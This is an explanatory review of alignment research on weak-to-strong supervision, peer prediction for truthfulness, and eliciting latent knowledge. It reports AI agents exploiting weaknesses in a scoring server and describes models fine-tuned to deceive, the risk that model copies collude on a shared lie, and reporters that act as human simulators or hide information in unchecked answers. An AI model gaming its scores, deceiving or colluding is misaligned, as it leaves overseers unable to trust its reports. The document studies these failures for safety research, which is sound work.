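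The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The team chose this pair because the gap between them was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours. There were three tasks, each with two possible answers and two test sets:

| Task | Training and familiar test questions | Unfamiliar test questions |
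|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Maths: is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Code: is this program correct? | TACO, easy to medium | TACO, medium-hard to very hard |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing approaches on the chat task. They trained the student on all the weak labels, on only the confident ones, and on labels from unsupervised elicitation. They also used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge. Their best PGR was 0.23.

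The agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. They had no access to the true labels. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR, and they shared findings and code. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they reached almost three times the human score.

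### A consistency probe and a swap test

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free probe from 2022, to decide which weak labels to trust. It then trains the student to prefer the same reply whichever one it reads first:

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders, and train a CCS probe on its activations at every layer. Keep the probe with the lowest loss.
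2. CCS can't distinguish a set of answers from its exact reverse, so choose the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the supervisor agree, use the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, use the lower one multiplied by a small constant.
4. Draw a new training set in which examples with higher weights appear more often. Fine-tune the student on it for one pass, using the weak labels and both orders of each pair.
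5. Change the student's trainable weights slightly in a random direction, and then in the opposite direction. Move towards whichever change makes its answers to 200 unlabelled training examples more confident and consistent, and repeat.
6. Do all of this from 16 random starting points and average the resulting students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

Suppose the probe is 90% confident and the supervisor 70%. If they agree, the example gets a weight of 0.9. If they disagree and the constant is 0.1, the weight is 0.07, so the example appears about a thirteenth as often.

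Step 5 uses no labels at all. Let p be the probability the student gives to the first reply when A comes first, and p′ the probability it gives to the first reply when B comes first. For each pair,

score = [1 − |p − (1 − p′)|] × |2p − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence:

| Student's behaviour | p | p′ | Consistency | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
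| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers B in both orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A student that prefers A scores the same as one that prefers B, so the weak labels have to point the student towards the better reply before step 5 begins. The swap test also can't remove a bias unrelated to order, since a student that always prefers the longer reply gets a perfect score.

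Wen and colleagues give one score for the whole procedure, so it is hard to tell how much the probe and the swap test each contribute. Some of the gain may come from averaging 16 students, since averaging several models often improves accuracy whatever labels they trained on.

### Estimating when the supervisor errs

Another method, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It replaces each weak label with an estimate of the true label that combines the weak label with the student's prior. The untrained student is asked to compare the two replies with several prompts and in both orders. The average of its answers is the basis for the prior, and their spread shows how much they depend on the prompt and order.

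The method then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example. Let t be the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both depend on the supervisor's confidence, the student's average answer, the stability of that answer, and whether the two models agree. The true answers are hidden, so the method chooses t and f to make the observed weak labels as probable as possible:

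P(supervisor picks A) = prior × t + (1 − prior) × f

where the prior is the student's probability that A is better.

Bayes' rule then gives the new label. Suppose the student's prior for A is 0.8 but the supervisor picks B. If the method estimates that the supervisor is right 80% of the time on examples like this one, the odds for A become 0.8 × 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.8, so the new label is 0.5. If it estimates only 55%, the odds are 0.8 × 0.45 to 0.2 × 0.55, and the new label is about 0.77, close to the prior. A KL penalty can produce a similar update, but it normally has one strength for all the labels, whereas EM Posterior sets a separate strength for each.

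The student trains on the new labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors and recalculate the labels. This process runs for two rounds in all. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, the statistical term for this kind of alternation.

Without true labels, the student's disagreement is the main evidence that the supervisor has made a mistake. As with the selective method, a confidently wrong student can therefore override correct labels, and mistakes that both models make go uncorrected.

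### Selecting labels that fit the student's representations

A third method, Overlap Density, reached 0.75 by training on only half of the weak labels. It favours a label if a simple classifier can predict it from the student's internal representation of the example, and if similar examples have the same label. It also favours examples with many close neighbours, and labels the supervisor is moderately confident about, ideally around 89%. The agents reasoned that very uncertain labels are probably noise and that very confident ones may reflect a shortcut.

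Similar signals had failed in EleutherAI's replication, which dropped the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with a classifier or with neighbouring examples. The tasks and students were different, and Overlap Density discards far more labels, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But systematic errors are also easy to predict and common among similar examples, so this kind of selection could keep them. The method's success may mean that the supervisor's errors on the chat task were mostly scattered rather than systematic.

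### Whether the methods transfer

The agents developed their methods on the chat task. Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to maths and code, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. The team attributes this to the method relying heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

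They tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method tried as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as EM Posterior.

Wen and colleagues blame the base model's prior, because the model's preferences when asked to choose between A and B were too weak to correct many labels. If the student's prior is 0.5 and the supervisor is right 80% of the time, A gets a new label of 0.2 when the supervisor chooses B. This only softens the supervisor's answer, so the student learns from much the same labels as in plain fine-tuning. The team suspects that the model had more useful preferences than this test brought out. They had it answer with a single letter, and did not try letting it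 reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations.

The student could also fail on chat data from other datasets. Le and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets the agents used, with weak labels from Qwen3 1.7B. They added a penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model. The student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 but scored 2.61 points below it on Anthropic's dataset of helpful replies. But the agents' methods had to work on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 as well as on HelpSteer, so their result is more convincing than one from familiar data alone.

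### How to read a PGR of 0.97

The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this. Even without such exploits, the score would have been inflated, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and use the results to choose what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set, in effect, a validation set, which is the data researchers use to choose between methods.

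Suppose 150 methods all have a true PGR of 0.50, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 150 scores will average about 0.63, even though no method is better than the others. PGR also magnifies small errors in accuracy. If the supervisor and the student trained on true labels are 10 points apart, a two-point error in accuracy changes PGR by 0.2.

Repeated scoring may do less damage in practice than this suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents submit up to several hundred models on each of eight tasks, including reward modelling. The agents saw only a score for each model, and their gains held up on separate data. The researchers summarised each improved model's recipe in at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the scores. In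 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model came within 5% of the original's performance or beat it. A recipe that short can't contain much information about particular test questions.

Agents often overfitted, however, when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. New agents working from short summaries couldn't reproduce the false gains. The reassuring result therefore applies only to agents that search normally rather than exploit the scoring. Having new agents try to reproduce gains from short summaries could also help to check the weak-to-strong methods.

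Another safeguard is to tell agents only whether a submission beats the previous best. In the same study, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on all eight tasks as agents that saw full scores. One-bit feedback also guarantees, at 95% confidence, that the final model's true accuracy is within 4.7 points of its measured accuracy, given 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements. The differences observed on separate data were at most 1.9 points. But if the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, the guaranteed margin of 4.7 points is almost half of the PGR scale.

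Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, especially since the best method also scored 0.94 on maths. The study gives good evidence that better use of weak labels can greatly improve this student's accuracy, but the method would probably score below 0.97 on new chat data.

The comparison with people is less informative. *takes on automating alignment*, a forum post, argues that human researchers could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. One of the agents' simpler methods, which reached 0.68, makes this somewhat more plausible. It trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. The human researchers had also tried training on confident labels, so they may have been close to a much better result.

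Because the search depends on PGR, developers would have to run it on questions with known answers and rely on the method it finds transferring to questions without them. Anthropic hopes that a general enough method could eventually train automated researchers to judge work that is harder to score. The failures on code and Sonnet 4 suggest that the current methods are not general enough for that.

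### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated these methods yet, but follow-up work has reused the automated search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as sycophancy and deception. This time, they hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. The method that scored highest on the agents' own benchmarks outperformed the untrained model on all ten hidden ones.

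Chen and colleagues also had a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 built its data from simple templates and public datasets, so this was not a test of learning from weak labels. Sonnet 5 also had an audit score to improve, which agents don't have in more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

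Wen and colleagues measured only accuracy in the weak-to-strong study, not honesty, so their best students could still be human simulators. HelpSteer's labels record which replies people preferred, so a student could score well by predicting the raters' preferences, regardless of its own judgement of the replies. It would also pass the swap test, because swapping the replies doesn't change which one the raters prefer.

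## Rewarding answers that help predict other models' answers

A student that tells its evaluator whatever the evaluator already believes can pass any test that only compares the student's own answers with one another. Peer prediction instead compares the answers of different models, and rewards a model when its answer helps predict another model's answer. The method needs no true labels, and its aim is for honest answers to earn the highest reward. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants.

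### Paying people for reports nobody can check

A website that pays each product reviewer for agreeing with the next one can give reviewers a reason to lie, as *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows. In the paper's example, half of all products are good. Buyers have a good experience with a good product 85% of the time, and with a bad product 45% of the time. A bad experience should lower a buyer's opinion of the product, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience, so the first buyer is more likely to be paid if she falsely reports a good one.

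Miller and colleagues pay instead for the prediction that her review implies. The website works out how likely the next review is to be good, which is 54% after a bad review and 71% after a good one. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to the review that actually came next, plus a constant to keep the payment from being negative. For the buyer with the bad experience, the two schemes compare as follows:

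| Her review | Chance of matching the next review | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (honest) | 46% | −0.69 |
| Good (dishonest) | 54% | −0.75 |

The expected log score is highest when the website's probabilities match her own, and only an honest review makes them match. This requires her to expect the next reviewer to be honest too, and the website to know how common good and bad experiences are. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, from 2004, drops the second requirement. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. The method still assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs.

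### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. The intuition is that well-informed people can predict the mistakes of badly informed ones, but not the other way round. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is three, but the correct one is four. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

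In their method, several models, called participants, answer the same question. In each round one participant is the source and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice:

1. It first sees the question, along with three earlier questions and the target's answers to them.
2. It then sees the same material with the source's answers to all four questions added.

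Each time, the researchers record the log-probability that the expert gives to the target's exact words. The source's score is the difference:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Every participant takes a turn in both roles with all the others, but it earns points only as the source.

Suppose the target answered "four" to the puzzle about the circles, and that the expert alone gives this answer a probability of 0.2. With invented probabilities, three different sources would score:

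| Source's answer | Expert's probability for "four" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the extra turn and answers "four" | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| "It depends on how the circle rolls" | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gives a convincing argument for "three" | 0.05 | −1.39 |

The expert only has to predict better after reading a good explanation than after a bad one. It doesn't have to solve the puzzle or decide who is right.

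The best answer can still get a negative score in a single round. If the target had said "three", the correct explanation might have lowered the expert's probability for that answer from 0.7 to 0.3, for a score of −0.85, while the misleading argument might have raised it to 0.9, for a score of 0.25. With these numbers, the correct explanation has the higher average score as long as more than about 31% of the targets answer "four".

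In practice the expert predicts whole answers, which typically contain hundreds of words of reasoning. In one example about a legal rule of evidence, a source's false answer lowered the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the source scored −16.4. Most of that number comes from the wording of the reasoning, because the conclusion takes up only a few words. Predicting the full text lets the method assess long answers, which a majority vote can't do, but it also means that similarity in style could raise a score.

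### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues call a participant honest if it reports its own answer, correct or not, and deceptive if it reports an altered version.

Their first theorem, which extends an earlier result, assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. That is, before any of them sees its own answer, they agree on the probability of each combination of answers the participants might have. If each receives its score as a reward, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can expect to gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward.

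The proof relies on mutual information, which measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about another on average. When everyone is honest and the experts predict as well as possible, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the targets' answers. Altering an answer, or leaving part of it out, can't add information about the targets' answers. The reward therefore favours informative answers as well as honest ones. The experts' reward is the logarithm of the probabilities they gave to the targets' answers, so their expected reward is highest when they report their probabilities honestly.

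Models trained on different data don't share a prior, so the second theorem lets priors vary. It assumes the priors are drawn independently from one population. It also limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, and how strongly one participant's answer can depend on another's. With enough participants and experts, it is very likely that no participant can expect to gain more than a small amount, ε, by being the only one to lie. The numbers of participants and experts needed grow roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many of each. This theorem applies to a slightly different score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

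Neither theorem shows that training will end at the honest equilibrium. Suppose every participant always answers "safe". The expert can then predict every answer with certainty, so everyone scores 0. A participant that starts to answer honestly still scores 0, because its answers can't improve a perfect prediction. This equilibrium is poor for everyone, but training that improves one model at a time can remain there because no model gains by changing its answers alone.

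Another equilibrium can also earn the same rewards as honest answers. If every participant swaps "safe" and "unsafe", and the experts learn to expect this, each answer is as informative about the others as before, so the rewards don't change. Contrast-consistent search has the same problem. Models that start from ordinary human language are perhaps more likely to settle on the usual meanings, but the theorems don't rely on that.

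Both theorems also cover only the case where one participant lies alone. Miller and colleagues had already identified collusion as a limitation of peer prediction for people, and it may be a bigger problem for language models. Copies of one model might tell the same lie without communicating, because the same reasoning could lead each of them to it.

A participant also earns no reward for reporting something that has no bearing on anyone else's answer, because the report can't help the expert. This gap matters especially for weak-to-strong generalisation, since developers would most like to learn this kind of thing from a model that knows more than every other. In their talk, Qiu and colleagues propose a large and varied pool of participants as a remedy for both problems, because it makes collusion harder and leaves a participant unsure whether it is the only one that knows something. They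 describe these remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

To test peer prediction as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy with peer prediction, using 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. They rewrote the multiple-choice questions to require free-form answers, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

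The participants were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, some of them told to give false but convincing answers. The expert, SmolLM-135M, had about a sixtieth as many parameters as the participants, and the team didn't fine-tune it for the task. For each question, the team paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

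Before any of this training, the model's accuracy was 50.8%. The results depended on how long the deceptive training had lasted:

| Deceptive training | Accuracy after deceptive training | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper describes this as recovering most of the loss, which slightly overstates the result. The repair lasted 6,400 steps, but accuracy almost stopped rising after 3,200, so more training on the same pairs would probably not have recovered the rest.

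The method's advantage over model judges is more impressive. Training on preference pairs built from a judge's 1-to-10 ratings of each answer restored less accuracy, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M or Mistral 7B, which is about fifty times larger. Even a model too small to grade the answers could help rank them when it only had to predict text.

This task was easier than the one that weak-to-strong research addresses. The damaged model was relearning what it could do a few thousand steps earlier, and the same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo deceptive training, but not that it can bring out abilities a model has never shown.

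Qiu and colleagues also see the result as evidence that the score stays reliable when a model trains against it. But they collected and scored the answers before the repair began, so the model couldn't try new answers and find some that scored well without being honest. They also didn't train the experts, although the theorems describe sources, targets and experts that all adapt to their rewards. The team lists training all three together as future work.

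### Why a smaller expert can work better

A judge usually becomes less reliable as the models it judges become more capable. Qiu and colleagues tested whether this also happens with peer prediction by comparing honest and deceptive copies of the same model. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. They measured how well the scores predicted which answers came from honest copies.

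Peer prediction worked better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked well when they were more than 100 times its size, whereas model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction also improved as the number of participants rose from 2 to 16, and groups of experts tended to do better than their best member.

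The researchers explain the effect of size by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. The informant's testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror has to rely on it, so honest testimony helps a great deal and false testimony does a lot of damage. The formula for the score fits this account. If an expert already gives the target's answer a probability of 0.9, even a perfect source can't score more than 0.11. If the expert starts at 0.2, the source can score up to 1.61. The benefit of using a weaker expert must have a limit, since an expert that understood nothing in the source's answer would give every source a score near 0.

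The trend is also less regular than the main result suggests. In a separate test, the team paired one honest and one deceptive copy of a model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher:

| Expert | Qwen2.5 7B participants | Qwen2.5 1.5B participants |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.3% | 62.4% |
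| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3% | 67.1% |

Small experts did well with the larger participants, but the best expert for the 1.5-billion-parameter participants was more than four times their size. The 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than a coin flip with the 7-billion-parameter participants. The juror analogy doesn't explain why the smaller and larger Qwen experts both did much better.

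Scores that separate honest from deceptive answers may still say little about which answers are correct. The team also measured the correlation between each answer's score and its correctness, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
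| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't explain the negative ones, which mean that correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The choice of expert therefore matters, and the researchers suggest trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This again assumes that the choice will transfer.

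### Shared errors and deceptive majorities

The peer prediction score seems to measure more than membership of the largest group of similar answers. Honest answers may simply resemble one another, which could explain all these results by making peer prediction a vote in which similar texts support each other. Qiu and colleagues tested this with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and smaller experts still had the advantage.

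Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive might do it more subtly, or only on some questions. The team therefore repeated the test with MisleadLM, a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned to mislead people through ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found the same pattern. This is better evidence than tests of instructed lying, but MisleadLM didn't learn to mislead by training on peer-prediction scores. A model trained on those scores for long enough might find ways to deceive that they reward.

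A false belief that all the participants share is a more basic problem, because they can state it honestly. If nearly every participant thinks the rolling circle turns three times, answers of "three" will predict one another well. An ideal expert might recognise that the one participant who says "four" is better informed, but it would still expect the others to say "three", so the correct answer would score close to zero. A weak expert might be persuaded by the correct answer and predict the others less well, which would give that answer a negative score. Adding models doesn't help if they learned the same misconception from similar training data. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem could get worse as models improve.

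The results by subject hint at the same weakness. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. They suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects, which would help the theorem's guarantee hold. A correct derivation may also give the expert something to follow, whereas a remembered fact and a common misconception may look equally plausible to a small model.

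The appendix also varies the number of deceptive participants. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, a copy generally scored higher by being honest than by deceiving if the others' answers stayed the same, even with three deceptive participants. But comparisons of the honest and deceptive copies' actual scores in that setting gave mixed results.

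These participants weren't colluding, since each wrote its false answers separately. Participants that agreed on the same false answer and argument would predict one another much better, and nobody has shown that a small expert could withstand such collusion. Human labels can have a similar problem even when nobody colludes. Crowd workers increasingly submit answers written by language models, and if several workers use the same model, their answers will agree for reasons unrelated to their own judgement. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether peer prediction can help to assess such data.

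In their talk, Qiu and colleagues also suggest adding people to the pool of participants, both to make it more varied and to represent human preferences. It would be harder for models to agree on a lie with people who weren't colluding with them. But people's misconceptions would also become prediction targets. A source that repeated those misconceptions could score well by making human answers easier to predict, which would reward a human simulator.

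## Honest answers and answers a supervisor would accept

Several methods, from the confidence loss to peer prediction, can fail by producing a human simulator. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this failure is so hard to rule out. They named the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to get a model to report honestly what it knows about things the people asking can't observe.

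"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond and whose machinery is controlled by an AI system. The system's predictor predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks the same. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

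Developers could add a second output, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They would train it on cases simple enough for a person to judge, and hope that it stays honest on the rest. An honest reporter looks up what the predictor takes to be true and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?", with a loss of 1 for any answer that differs from the supervisor's:

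| What happens | Supervisor | Honest model | Human simulator | Honest model's loss | Simulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief leaves with nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| The thief tapes a photograph over the lens, and its edge shows | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| The thief makes the camera replay old footage | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

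Both models have zero loss on the first three cases, which the supervisor can judge. Adding more cases like these, however many, would not distinguish the models. They differ only on the fourth case, which the supervisor gets wrong. If the developers include that case in the training data by mistake, training penalises the honest model.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would generalise honestly, because the predictor has already worked out what happened. They don't claim that training will produce the simulator, but they want a method that works however the model thinks, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one possible model for which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail but give little evidence of how often it would.

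The obvious remedy is to train on cases that would fool the supervisor, with labels from someone who knows the right answer. One person could plan the tampering and label the result while others watch. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred faults and the planner exploits one. An observer might think of three others, check those, and conclude that nothing is wrong. An honest model would then match the planner's label, unlike a model that imitates the observer.

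A model could also match the planner's labels by simulating a more careful person who checks all hundred faults. That model would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Giving supervisors AI assistants or better information reduces the number of cases where the honest model and the simulator differ, but some may remain.

### Adding a consistency term

Suppose the developers also penalise contradictions. In the fourth case, where the camera replays old footage, they ask three related questions:

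| Question | Honest model | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |
| Has anyone taken the diamond? | Yes | No |
| Does the video show the room as it is now? | No | Yes |

Neither column contains a contradiction, so the new term is zero for both models. The supervisor's picture of the vault is false but coherent, so a model that copies it is coherent too. The term could penalise the simulator where the supervisor's beliefs conflict, but even there a model could avoid the penalty by answering as the supervisor would after noticing and resolving the conflict.

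Checks that compare different situations are harder to pass. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a thief who puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The thief tries repeatedly, taking half as long each time. The first nine attempts are visible on the video, but the tenth happens between two frames. An honest model gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas a simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

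Developers could penalise such jumps if they could measure how much two situations differ. The natural measure, the distance between the predictor's internal states, can be small even when the situations are very different. For example, if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, inserting "not" produces a nearly identical sentence that describes a very different situation.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a statistical check. Suppose some innocent-looking action, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, helps corrupt the camera. When this action occurs, the predictor correctly assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A supervisor who doesn't understand the action considers tampering and a working vault equally likely explanations.

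Whenever the diamond looks safe, a simulator gives one of the supervisor's two explanations, tampering or a safe diamond, and almost never both. It reports each in 25% of cases but both in less than 1%, whereas two independent events that common would coincide in about 6%. The honest model's answers don't show this pattern, so developers could penalise the pattern.

To avoid the penalty, the simulator would have to adjust its answers, which would require information about the direction of the supervisor's errors. If the developers choose the comparisons at random, its answers would also have to fit situations it hasn't seen. Consistency might therefore help by making simulation more work than answering honestly, which is a version of Leike's point about consistent liars.

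Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also think cheating could take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to translate an enormous predictor's knowledge, since a model only twice as detailed as the supervisor's picture of the world might reveal most of the supervisor's mistakes. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and leave open the possibility that some consistency check gives honesty a large advantage.

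### Adding a penalty for leaving the prior

A conservative objective instead minimises the number of labels the model disagrees with plus λ times the model's distance from the prior. If the labels are all correct, the honest model and the simulator both agree with every label, so the one closer to the prior has the lower loss, whatever the value of λ. The value of λ matters once the labels contain systematic errors, because the simulator reproduces those errors and the honest model doesn't.

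Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the untrained model disagrees with 300 of them. Suppose also that training can produce only the honest model or the simulator, or leave the model as it was. With invented distances, the honest model has the lowest loss in these ranges:

| Honest model's distance | Simulator's distance | Systematic errors in the labels | Values of λ that favour honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
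| 40 | 60 | 0 | any up to 7.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 5 | 0.25 to about 7.4 |
| 40 | 60 | 200 | none |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | none |

In the third row, no value of λ selects the honest model, because it beats the simulator only when λ is above 10 but loses to the untrained model when λ is above 2.5. In the fourth row, honest reporting is the larger change to the model, so the penalty disfavours it even though every label is correct. A conservative objective favours honesty only if honest reporting changes the model less than simulating the supervisor does, and the difference is large enough to make up for the supervisor's systematic errors.

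There are reasons to expect training to produce either an honest reporter or a simulator of the supervisor. A simulator needs a whole model of how a person reasons, while an honest reporter only has to find where the predictor represents the answer. But as AI systems grow, a person's model of the world stays the same size, while translating the predictor's representations into human terms may get harder. If a predictor represented a room as physical fields, for example, an honest reporter would need a complicated translation to say how many people were in it.

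The predictor may also already contain a model of human reasoning, as language models probably do, and a simulator could reuse it. Answering the way a person does might then require only a very small change.

Christiano and colleagues found similar problems with other penalties. One favours reporters that answer from an early stage of the predictor's calculations, since the predictor has to work out what happened to the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out that the supervisor will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief will take it. A reporter that had learned to answer as early as possible could say "safe" after the first step.

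Errors in the labels seem more manageable to them, if something already favours honesty. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is sure it is wrong, and train another model to point out ways the person might be mistaken. They could also recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. Error-free labelling is a demanding standard, because labelling a billion examples without a mistake would require an error rate below one in a billion.

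The proposed practical measure is to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that goes wrong has most likely become a simulator, so when reporters disagree, a report of tampering deserves more weight, even if it comes from a minority. This requires at least one reporter to detect the tampering, and it stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms.

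The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes to proposals that handled every counterexample it had already listed, but it had new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

One popular idea, related to peer prediction, was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But a simulator could pass the second AI useful information through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions nobody can check. Consistency rules make this harder, but they still leave some details free, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and a simulator could encode information in those.

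### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned the informal argument into a theorem. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a network in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark a model's decision and its reward. For a model that judges whether programs are correct, the diagram has four main parts:

- Y is whether the program is correct.
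- D is the model's answer.
- E is the supervisor's verdict. (They call the supervisor an evaluator, since it could be an automatic check.)
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

During training, the programs are simple enough for the supervisor to see whether they are correct, so an arrow runs directly from Y to E. Later programs may contain faults too subtle to see, and the supervisor then has to guess from indirect evidence whether the programs are correct.

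An honest answer is the one the model considers most probable given what it observes. A model is robustly capable under a set of conditions if it earns the highest possible expected reward under each of them. A training strategy consists of the reward, a way of collecting data and a learning algorithm. A strategy is indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either.

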